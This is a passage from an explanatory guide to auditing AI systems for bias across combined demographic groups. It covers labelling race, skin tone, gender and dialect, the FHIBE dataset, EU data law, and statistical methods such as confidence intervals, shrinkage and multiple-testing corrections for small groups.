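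Patients bear the harm from these errors, whoever is speaking. If the software mishears a nurse with a strong accent, the wrong dose can go into the patient's record. The test therefore has to include the voices of staff.

The hospital then draws up its list:

| Attribute or condition | Reason to consider it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Known gap in speech recognition; history of unequal treatment | Cross with sex and age |
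| Sex | Differences in pitch | Cross with race and age |
| Age | Voices change; older patients often take more medicines | Cross with race and sex |
| Patient's first language | Accent | Cross with age only |
| Speech impairment, for example after a stroke | Unusual speech; risk of neglect | Recruit extra patients, report separately |
| Staff member's first language | Accent | Report separately |
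| Microphone and background noise | Quality of the recording | Cross with every group |
| Insurance | Uninsured patients may have fewer chances to correct a record | List as relevant, do not test |
| Sexual orientation, marital status | No likely effect on the sound | Leave out |

The known gap comes from a study, cited by Barocas and colleagues, in which five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. This hospital's software may perform differently, but the study makes race an obvious attribute to test with enough patients to get a firm answer.

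The hospital can recruit 400 patients. Four ethnic groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian), two sexes and two age bands make 16 combined groups with 25 patients each. Adding three categories of first language would make 48 groups with about 8 patients each, and some, such as older white men who grew up speaking Spanish, would be nearly empty. The hospital therefore crosses first language only with age, which gives six groups drawn from the same 400 patients. It picks this pair because older patients who learned English late may have stronger accents and tend to have longer lists of medicines, which give the software more chances to make errors.

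Another 40 patients have speech impairments. Splitting them across the 16 groups would leave only two or three in each, so the hospital reports them as one group. It accepts that it will not learn whether the software fails older Black women with impaired speech in particular. Comparing microphones requires no extra patients, because two can record every appointment side by side. Engineers can later mix noise from the emergency department into the same recordings.

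The hospital also has to decide whether patients should read from a script. In the study of commercial products, Black and white speakers said the same words. The part of the software that predicts which words go together therefore had the same text to work with, so a gap pointed to the part that interprets sounds. The hospital wants to know whether to use the software, so it tests real appointments, where patients use their own grammar and vocabulary. It asks each patient to read a short passage afterwards to help explain any gap it finds. Because the recordings contain medical details and the labels are sensitive, it also asks patients for consent and has its privacy and legal staff approve the plan.

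Finally, the hospital records what it did not test and why. It left out insurance because insurance is unlikely to affect the sound of a voice. It expects to recruit only a handful of Native American or multiracial patients, so it will publish how many of each took part and draw no conclusions about either group until it can pool recordings with other hospitals. A hospital in Anchorage would have to include Alaska Native patients among the groups it crosses from the start. One in Delhi would have to replace race with caste, region and first language.

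## Defining and labelling the attributes

After the hospital decides to cross race with sex and age, it still has to put each patient into a category. It could ask patients how they describe themselves, copy a category from their medical records or let staff judge by looking. These methods will sometimes put the same patient in different categories, so the choice of method can change who counts as an older Black woman.

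Attributes can also be grouped as demographic, phenotypic or cultural. Demographic attributes, such as race, gender and age, are the categories used in censuses and discrimination laws. Phenotypic attributes are observable features of the body, such as skin tone or hair type. Cultural attributes, such as religion, dialect and caste, come from a person's family or community and may not be visible on the body. An audit by skin tone can detect that a camera fails on people with dark skin in a dim room, but not that a hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants with Romani surnames.

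### Skin type or race

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted members of parliament by skin type instead of race for two reasons. First, appearance varies widely within a racial category. People who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how well a product works for darker-skinned ones. Second, racial categories differ between countries and change over time, which matters for a test set that includes people from both Senegal and Finland. Results by ethnicity alone, like those for the UK police face search, cannot show whether false matches affect all Black women equally or mainly those with the darkest skin.

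Race is the better attribute when the harm comes from how people treat each other. Buolamwini and Gebru accept race labels for data such as those used to predict reoffending, which depend partly on whom the police choose to stop. Similarly, a tool that screens CVs receives an applicant's name but not their skin colour, and it may have been trained on the decisions of recruiters who reacted to names that suggest race. A Black applicant with light skin therefore runs the same risk as one with dark skin.

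Skin tone has social effects separate from those of race. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites research that links perceived skin tone to wages, education and health within minority groups in the United States. Neither skin tone nor race can stand in for the other, but some researchers have merged them. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers and found four that used racial terms, including "Asian-skin", as skin tone labels. Only nine of the 50 described in detail their labelling process, its uncertainty and the resulting mix of skin tones.

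### Scales and measurements of skin tone

Dermatologists originally used Fitzpatrick skin type, the six-point scale in Gender Shades, to choose doses of ultraviolet light for phototherapy, as *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* explains. The scale classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight. It began with four types, and the two darkest came later. Three of the six can apply to people perceived as white, so the categories for everyone else are coarse. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, to represent a wider range of people. It has ten colour swatches.

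Annotators often disagree about a person's exact skin tone. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), independent annotators labelled 1,000 people on the Monk scale. They chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time.

Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk and several Google employees, report better results. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled photographs of 19 people, with 25 labels for each photograph. The median label was within one step of Monk's own for all but one person. But a median of 25 labels hides individual disagreements, and these 19 people spanned the whole scale, which made them easier to tell apart. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated photographs of 90 hospital patients on both scales. Each annotator rated consistently, but agreement between annotators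 was only moderate to low.

The Monk scale doesn't seem to be any easier to apply than the Fitzpatrick scale. Barrett and colleagues had 165 people in the United States label photographs using one scale or the other. Their agreement didn't differ significantly between the scales, though it was higher for photographs of faces than for images of skin conditions. The main reason to use the Monk scale is therefore its coverage of darker skin.

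Where annotators live also affects their labels. In a small test by Schumann and colleagues, professional photographers in India mostly placed one person at tones 3 to 5 on the Monk scale, while photographers in the United States chose 5 to 7. An auditor who split the scale in the middle would usually count that person as lighter-skinned using the Indian labels and often as darker-skinned using the American ones. The larger experiment also found systematic differences between regions. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions, especially for difficult images. If the evaluator knows where people will use the product, annotators from that region may be the best choice.

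A colorimeter, a device that measures skin colour directly, removes the need for annotators. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, repeated colorimeter readings had a reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Two people using the Monk scale in the same clinic reached 0.75 on a measure of agreement beyond chance. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures the consistency of a device's repeated readings and the second measures agreement between two people.

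Skin colour taken from a photograph is much less dependable than a colorimeter reading. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Accurate measurement therefore requires the person to be present, which rules it out for most existing collections of photographs. A colorimeter suits a test of a camera or a medical sensor, but a study of discrimination needs data on how people perceive someone's skin.

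### Who assigns the label

Evaluators can get labels for most attributes in three ways:

| Type of label | Source | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | The person | Does the product work for Black women who use it? | Costly, and people may decline to answer or misreport |
| Perceived | Annotators who see or hear the person | Does the model do worse on people who look like Black women? | Annotators disagree |
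| Inferred | Software, or clues such as a name | Do old records without labels contain signs of a gap? | Errors are often systematic |

Perceived labels are the only option for AI-generated images, because the images don't show real people who could report their own attributes. For real users, self-reports are usually better, and the two kinds of label can differ systematically. In the study of 90 hospital patients, annotators' ratings were often darker than the patients' own for patients who had described themselves as light, and lighter for those who had described themselves as dark. Perceived labels therefore moved people towards the middle of the scale, where they are most likely to be put in the wrong group when the scale is divided.

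Inferred labels can be missing or wrong for the people an audit is about. Software that estimates skin tone usually gives no label to anyone whose face it fails to detect. Software that infers race from names would probably label a Black woman called Emily Clark as white. If a hiring tool treats distinctively Black names worse, the results for Black applicants in an audit that infers race from names would cover only those who have such names.

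### How wrong labels change a gap

Random labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller, and they do the most damage to small combined groups. Take the earlier example of 1,000 people, in which a model was wrong about 35% of the 50 minority women and 5% of everyone else. Suppose that annotators now get some labels wrong at random:

| Labels | People labelled as minority women | Actual minority women among them | Measured error rate |
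|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50 | 50 | 35% |
| Ethnicity wrong for 10% of people | 85 | 45 | 21% |
| Ethnicity and gender each wrong for 10% | 94 | about 40 | 18% |

Mislabelling the ethnicity of a tenth of the 400 majority women puts 40 people for whom the model works well into the group of minority women, which has only 45 correctly labelled members. When gender labels are unreliable too, most people in the group don't belong there. Larger groups are affected less. With ethnicity wrong for 10% of people, the measured rate for the minority as a whole falls only from 12.5% to 10.2%. Labels can therefore be accurate enough for auditing single attributes but not combinations of them.

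Labelling errors can also create a false gap between groups' error rates if they tend to occur in the same cases as the model's errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 lighter-skinned and 1,000 darker-skinned people, and a tenth of the photographs in each group are badly lit. The model fails on 50% of the badly lit faces and 5% of the others, whatever the skin tone, so its true error rate is 9.5% for both groups. If annotators label every lighter-skinned person in a badly lit photograph as darker, the measured error rates become 5% for lighter skin and 13.2% for darker skin.

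Poor labels can make an analysis point to the wrong attribute. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) modelled a case in which face recognition performance depended on skin lightness and not on race. When the lightness measurements were noisy, the analysis could wrongly pick out race as a key factor, because race is correlated with skin tone and so carries some of the information lost to the noise. The same study found that Fitzpatrick types matched self-reported race more closely than they matched measured skin lightness, so an audit that uses them may partly be measuring race.

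The labels for the right answer can also be wrong, as was a concern with the chest X-rays. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined SkinCon, a dataset in which annotators recorded visible signs of skin disease. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that an annotator recorded redness were about one-sixth as high on dark skin as on light skin. Some of the difference may be real, because redness can be harder to see on dark skin, but annotators may also have overlooked redness.

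### Gender labels

Gender Shades used only the labels "male" and "female" because the products it tested returned only those labels. The companies did not say whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru assigned the reference labels based on each politician's name, title and appearance. They acknowledge that these labels do not capture the complexity of gender or address transgender identities.

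If gender is labelled only as male or female, non-binary people have no correct label. Errors on transgender women can also be hidden, because their results are averaged with those of all other women. Adding a third category helps, but it requires a large test set. If 1–2% of 1,000 participants are non-binary, splitting them into four ethnic groups leaves about two to five people in each.

Annotators who guess gender from appearance may also make the same mistakes as the model being tested. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of people who had stated their own pronouns. CLIP often misgendered people whose hair did not fit a stereotype, such as those with long hair who use "he". An annotator who had only the photograph might have made the same guess, and the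 audit would then have counted CLIP's answer as correct.

Pronouns are an imperfect measure of gender, since transgender women and other women may all choose "she". Xiang and colleagues preferred them because people usually share their pronouns openly, while gender identity and sex can be sensitive information, especially for gender minorities.

### Dialect, religion and caste

Cultural attributes are harder to label from the outside, and the best label depends on how the harm would occur. If face detection fails on people who wear headscarves, the evaluator should label the clothing rather than the religion, because many Muslim women do not wear a headscarf and some women of other faiths do. A hiring tool is more likely to react to signs of religion on a CV, such as a name, a school or voluntary work at a mosque. An evaluator can test for this by varying those signs, as in the experiments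 that swapped names.

Many people speak one dialect at home and another to a doctor, so the hospital would do better to label the dialect of each recording rather than of each patient, with help from listeners who know the dialect. Race is a weak substitute for these labels. If the software makes more errors on African American English, results for all Black patients will understate the gap, because many of them did not speak that dialect during their appointment.

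India's official caste categories, such as Scheduled Castes, each cover many communities, so a result for a whole category is also an average across those communities. In the study of science and mathematics explanations described earlier, the prompt stated each student's caste. Real students rarely mention theirs, although a surname may suggest it, so an evaluator who wants to know what they experience would also need to test surnames.

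### What FHIBE records

The photographs in the CLIP test come from the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom gave consent and can withdraw it later without losing their payment. Of the 27 other datasets that Xiang and colleagues examined, most used images scraped from the internet, and only four included any mention of consent. Casual Conversations v2, a larger consent-based collection with 5,567 people, mostly shows heads and shoulders indoors.

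Participants supplied nearly all the personal labels themselves. They gave their age and pronouns, and chose one or more ancestries from five world regions and 20 subregions, which Xiang and colleagues considered more stable than national racial categories. The label list in the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* also includes two self-reported skin tones, the person's natural one and the one visible in each photograph, so an evaluator can separate skin tone from the effect of the light. The list has no entry for religion, caste or dialect, so a category such as "Southern Asia" groups every caste in the region together.

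Self-reports are not always honest, though. Suppliers paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, and this may have encouraged fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images that might not have shown the person who submitted them. The removed images were more likely to show people who were older or had lighter skin.

The project was also expensive. Collecting 28,703 images cost about $308,500, and checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000. Only 10,318 images made it into the dataset, so each one cost more than $70, not counting the work of 25 staff.

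Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and outlining bodies. The largest performance gaps appeared between groups defined by several attributes. Groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry had much larger gaps than groups defined by only one of them, which is evidence against using skin tone as a stand-in for ancestry. Part of the increase is automatic, because splitting groups can never narrow the gap between the best and worst groups.

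The comparison of specific groups is more convincing. It included only groups with at least ten people, and the differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. These are the results for two face detectors:

| Detector | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | "She", skin type I, Asian ancestry | "He", skin type II, African ancestry |
| MTCNN | "She", skin type II, African ancestry | "He", skin type IV, European ancestry |

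The RetinaFace detector did worst on light-skinned men of African ancestry. An audit by skin type alone would have grouped them with light-skinned Europeans, and an audit by ancestry alone with darker-skinned Africans. MTCNN did best on women with the same skin type and ancestry, so which groups need attention depends on the detector.

The other labels helped explain some of the gaps. Both detectors found the faces of people who use "she" more accurately than those of people who use "he". One reason for RetinaFace's gap was that baldness made faces harder to detect. When the task was to find whole people instead of faces, models did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in another dataset, FACET. For one model, the skin tone gap was no longer significant in FHIBE images where most of the body was visible. An auditor with only demographic labels might have blamed skin tone for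 a difference that came from people's poses.

### Privacy and the law

Detailed labels make people easier to identify. Crossing age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin type divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups. The median group has nine images, and the smallest have one. Participants contributed about six images each, so a typical group may contain only one or two people.

Published results can reveal private facts in the same way. If a hiring audit lists one Native American woman with a selection rate of 0%, anyone who knows she applied learns that the tool rejected her. Leaving out her row may not help, because readers could subtract the other rows from the total.

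Sony AI collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but publishes only overall figures. This protects the participants, but outside researchers cannot use the public data to check whether a model fails disabled Black women. As a compromise, the organisation that holds the data could run tests for outsiders and release results only for groups above a minimum size, though the smallest groups would still go unreported.

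European law restricts such labels too. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others. Gender and age do not get this protection, so a European company can usually compare older women with younger men more easily than Black women with white men. Explicit consent is one way to use protected data lawfully, but a company may be unable to get it from everyone in the records it already holds.

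The EU's AI Act contains an exception that allows the use of protected data to detect and correct bias. At first it covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which took effect in July 2026. The new exception also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that deploy AI. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

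The use of the data must also be "strictly necessary". National Law Review reports that EU data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep this test. An organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

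The exception permits testing but does not require it. High-risk systems have a separate duty to check for bias, but the new regulation postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules may change again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a separate law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

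Some of the conditions make it harder to test combined groups. Anonymising data often merges or removes the smallest groups, so an evaluator studying combinations has a good argument that anonymised data is inadequate. But the ban on access by other parties, read literally, would keep out independent auditors and prevent hospitals from pooling their records. The duty to delete data also makes it harder to build up a small group over several years. A European hospital with only a handful of multiracial patients to test would probably need their consent to keep the recordings until it had enough patients.

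## Measuring performance when groups are small

The hospital in the earlier example could recruit 400 patients, which left 25 in each of its 16 combined groups. Suppose the speech recogniser makes a serious mistake, such as a wrong dose, in the notes of 5 of the 25 older Black women. The measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 39%. If the hospital measured the same 20% rate across all 200 women, the range would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

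### How groups multiply

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so n of them produce 2ⁿ. Attributes with more values multiply the groups faster. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

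2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

Age is not even on the list. A test of 10,000 people would have an average of fewer than four in each group.

Real groups also vary in size, so as they are split further, the smallest have very few people left long before the average group does. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups defined by race, sex and age, 8 had fewer than ten people.

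Even a fairly large group can have too few of the cases a metric is calculated from. For example, measuring the false negative rate of a model that predicts deaths in hospital requires enough patients who died. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) splits hospital patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median group had about 45 patients but only 5 deaths, and with 5 deaths, each one the model misses raises the false negative rate by 20 percentage points.

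### How uncertain a measured rate is

The standard error describes how much a measured rate would typically vary if an evaluator repeated the test with new people. For a true rate p and n independent people, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. These are the results for a measured error rate of 10%:

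| People | Errors | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 points | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 points | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 6.7 points | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |

Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many people.

The simple interval is unreliable for small groups. With 20 people, it can include negative error rates, and if the model made no errors, it runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 people are too few to show that the model never makes errors. The Wilson interval avoids these problems by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true rate and keeping the rates that fit the observed count. For no errors among 20 people, it runs from 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that simple 95% intervals contained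 the true rate only 92.5% of the time in tests with 100 questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

The gap between two groups' error rates is less certain than either rate, because the sampling error in both rates contributes to it. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. The rates have standard errors of 3 and 4 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. With the same error rates but only 20 people in each group, it would run from about −12 to 32 points.

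A test's power is the chance that it detects a real gap. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical test detected a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. Smaller gaps take far more data to detect. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, reports 9% power to detect a 5-point gap with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

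Some groups are too small for any result to count as significant. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, the probability that it rejects all four members of a group by chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%, above the usual 5% cut-off. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of any size, so an auditor can check before a test whether it could produce a significant result.

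### More photographs or more people

The formula for the standard error requires independent observations, and several photographs of one person are not independent. If face recognition software confuses a woman with someone else in one picture, it will probably do so in others.

In the UK police face search test, the National Physical Laboratory ran about 585 searches (estimated from the average number per volunteer) using photographs of 60 Black women who were not in the database. If the searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false positive rate would be about 1.2 points. If each woman's photographs always gave the same result, it would be 3.9 points, because the effective sample size would be 60. The laboratory reported 2.6 points, about what 132 independent searches would give.

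A standard formula gives this effective sample size:

effective sample = total measurements / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of measurements per person, and ρ is how closely one person's results resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). The laboratory's figures imply a ρ of about 0.4. At that value, doubling the number of photographs of each woman would raise the effective sample size from 132 to only about 142, while doubling the number of women would raise it to 264.

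Comparing pairs of faces adds a complication because one photograph can appear in many pairs, which makes the results dependent on each other. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) review methods for such data in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* and note that researchers have often overlooked this dependence.

Treating repeated measurements as independent can change an audit's conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the study in which five commercial speech recognisers made more errors for Black speakers. It contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender together had an effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects remained. The invented hospital should likewise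 count its 25 older Black women as 25 observations, even though they may speak tens of thousands of words.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Results for other groups can improve the estimate for a small one. If a model is wrong about 10% of people overall and 6 of 20 in one group, the group's true error rate is probably above 10% but below the measured 30%, because small groups often produce extreme results by chance. Statisticians therefore move, or "shrink", the measured rate towards a common value:

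estimate = common rate + w × (measured rate − common rate)

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

The sampling variance is the square of the standard error. Suppose that true error rates typically differ between groups by about 5 points. A measured rate of 30% is then adjusted less in larger groups, to 17% in a group of 20, 25% in a group of 100 and 29% in a group of 1,000.

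The three methods below replace the single common rate with a more detailed prediction for each group.

**Bayesian estimation.** Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use hierarchical logistic regression. They work with log-odds, a scale that keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%, and write each group's value as

baseline + the effect of each of its attributes + the group's own deviation

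The estimate for Black women starts from a prediction based on the data for women and for Black people. The method assumes that groups' deviations from their predictions follow a bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the curve's width from the data. The estimate for a large group can move far from its prediction, while the estimate for a group of five stays close. The method then averages over many sets of values that fit the data and uses their spread to measure the uncertainty.

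To test this, Foulds and colleagues estimated a fairness score from 1% of a dataset and compared it with the score from the full dataset. The score is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' outcome rates. On US census data, the average error fell from 2.1 with raw rates to 0.34, so the ratio was typically off by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 8. On the COMPAS data, the error fell less, from 0.54 to 0.39, and a Bayesian model without the group deviations had an even lower error of 0.21. Both tests may have been easier than a real audit, because Foulds and colleagues had merged the rarest racial categories into "other". They also treated the typical estimate from all their models on the full data as the true score.

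**Structured regression.** Herlihy and colleagues start with the measured rate for every group. They describe each group by a list of features: its sex, age band and race, its exact combination of the three, and other facts such as how often its members had been in hospital. They then choose an effect for each feature by minimising

sum over groups of (estimate − measured rate)² / sampling variance + λ × total size of the effects

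The second part is a penalty, known as the lasso, that sets an effect to zero unless it improves the fit enough. The method returns the raw rates when λ is zero and gives every group the same estimate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by checking predictions on held-out data. They assume that a few features explain most of the differences, and that sampling variance depends only on group size.

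A test of structured regression treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from them. The method's estimates were much more accurate than raw rates, particularly for groups of up to 25 people, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without missing the true value more often. Two older, simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate. The main advantage of structured regression is its established way to calculate intervals, which matters because ordinary formulas give intervals that are too narrow for shrunken estimates.

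*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also divides a group's result into a shared level, an effect for each attribute, an effect for each combination and sampling error. It assumes that all of these follow normal distributions. To choose how much each kind of effect should vary, it uses a formula that estimates the method's own error from the data, so it doesn't need to hold any data back.

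SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model. Khodak and colleagues used US census data to evaluate an income model in 50 states and territories, with a tenth of the data. Sharing information roughly halved the error in the performance estimates for a typical state, though it made the estimates worse in two. In a speech recognition test with 20 sets of recordings, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The organisations need to share only group averages and sizes, so hospitals could pool results without exchanging recordings.

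All three methods can hide a group that really is unusual. If the model in the first example truly fails 30% of a group, an estimate of 17% from 20 people is much too low. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results "towards less disparity" and could make people too optimistic about fairness. In the speech data, structured regression moved the estimate for Black men, who had the highest error rate, towards the average.

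Predictions from separate attributes are least helpful when the attributes interact, which is what intersectional analysis is meant to detect. In the earlier cancellation example, predicting from gender and ethnicity separately would give 10% for all four groups, although the true rates were 0% or 20%. Each method lets a group's estimate differ from its prediction, but only as much as the data justify. The estimate is most likely to stay too close to the prediction for a single unusual group among dozens of ordinary ones, because the ordinary groups make large deviations look rare. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw count and rate next to each adjusted estimate, with intervals for the raw rate and the estimate.

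### False alarms from testing many groups

A test at the usual 5% level will falsely show a gap in about 1 of 20 groups that have none. An auditor who runs 32 independent tests on a perfectly fair model has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. With 2,592 groups, the auditor would likely get about 130 false alarms.

Three corrections are common, and they can give different answers. Suppose an auditor tests five groups and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.045 and 0.40. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model treated the groups equally.)

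| Method | Rule | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each p-value must be below 0.05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Each must be below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 | 1 |
| Holm | The smallest must be below 0.05 / 5, the next below 0.05 / 4, and so on until one fails | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest p-value below its rank × 0.05 / 5, and accept it and all smaller ones | 3 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. Holm finds at least as many real gaps, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, which suits an exploratory search where someone will check each finding. Holm is the better choice when a single finding could lead to a public accusation or a lawsuit.

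Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups, where tests already have low statistical power. The National Physical Laboratory gave this as its reason for not correcting. If Holm's method were applied to the 12 main comparisons in its tables, its main result, the gap in false positives between Black women and Black men, would still be significant, but the gap between women and men overall (p = 0.025) would not.

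*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for medical imaging, combines several of these precautions. The user sets a minimum group size and a limit on how many attributes to cross. The toolbox calculates Wilson intervals for rates and applies Holm's correction. To test a gap, it shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

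The toolbox limits the number of tests by comparing each group with people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out young men and older women, so a significant result could be due to sex, age or the combination. Testing whether young women in particular are worse off also requires other comparisons.

### What to do about a group that is still too small

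Sometimes no statistical method can rescue a result. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, tested models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. Their dataset from a Boston hospital had 599 labelled scans. These are the results for one model, where random guessing would score about 33%:

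| Patients | Scans in the dataset | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 73.6% | 62.7% to 83.8% |
| Black | 27 | 62.7% | 0% to 100% |
| Asian | 43 | 59.7% | 33.3% to 100% |
| Latino | 17 | 88.7% | 33.3% to 100% |

Each of the three test sets contained only three to eight scans from each of the smaller groups. The interval for Black patients ran from 0% to 100%, so the model may work very well or badly for them. No difference between racial groups was significant, even before a correction for multiple tests. The model's accuracy was 80.5% for women and 69.8% for men, but that gap was not significant either. A result for Black women would have been even less clear, because it would have rested on one or two scans per test set.

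**Collecting data from more people** is the only remedy that adds information about the group itself, but it is slow if researchers wait for patients to arrive. About 3% of patients in the Boston data were Latino, so a hospital that tested patients as they came in would need to test about 3,400 to reach 100 Latino patients. Feeney and colleagues therefore call for researchers to recruit underrepresented groups deliberately.

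**Oversampling** means including more people from a small group than its share of the population. For a chest X-ray test, Sutariya and Petersen sampled up to 35 positive cases of each diagnosis from each of five racial groups, and kept one recording per patient. The police face search test included 60 Black women, while a sample of 401 people that matched arrest figures would have included about four. Evaluators have to weight the groups back to their real shares before they calculate an overall rate. The extra records also have to come from new people, because copying the records of 20 people 50 times produces 1,000 rows and a falsely narrow confidence interval.

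**Synthetic data** are records that software generates to resemble real ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) argues for using them in tests because evaluation is least accurate for small groups, which are often the most vulnerable. But if the software was trained on records of only six Hispanic women over 80, most of what it generates about them must come from patterns in other groups. Synthetic records therefore carry the same risk as shrinkage, and a large number of them can make the result look more certain than it is. They are more useful for finding possible problems than for showing that a model is safe.

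**Merging groups** gives a more precise estimate, but for the combined group rather than for each original group. It can work when there is good reason to think that the groups are alike, but a category such as "other" rarely meets that condition. An earlier version of the Boston data had an "other" category for race. Feeney and colleagues went back to the hospital records and found that most of the people in it were Asian or had no recorded race, so better records made the merger unnecessary.

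Reporting that the result is unknown is often the most accurate choice, but someone still has to decide whether to use the model. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules for this decision. An optimist accepts a model until the data show that it falls below a required standard for some group, while a pessimist rejects it until the data show that it meets the standard for every group.

Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy, and the model is right about 12 of 20 people in a group. The 90% interval that Himmelreich and colleagues use runs from 42% to 78%. The optimist accepts the model because the top of the interval is above 70%, and the pessimist rejects it because the bottom is below 70%. The pessimist would also reject a model that was right about 16 of the 20, and would accept that level of accuracy only in a group of about 44 or more. The optimist's rule gives developers a reason to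 avoid collecting data, since it almost never rejects a model tested on only five people. When Himmelreich and colleagues added data in experiments on standard datasets, scores under both rules mostly rose. But they also retrained the models on the larger samples, so some of the rise probably came from better models.

The pessimist's rule seems right where errors can cause serious harm, as in medicine or policing. But applying it strictly to every combination would rule out almost any model, because some groups will always be tiny. A third label, "unresolved", avoids treating missing evidence as evidence in either direction. For example, in its audit of software that handles requests for insurers to approve treatment, the company Anterior concludes that there is no meaningful gap only if the test had at least an 80% chance of finding one, and calls weaker results inconclusive (*Anterior's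 Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, 2026).

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing each group's size, raw gap and confidence interval, and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It also suggests safeguards that do not depend on statistical significance. For example, the hospital could have a clinician check every dose in the notes of patients from unresolved groups, and use the corrections to gather the missing evidence.

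## Searching across many groups and scoring the result

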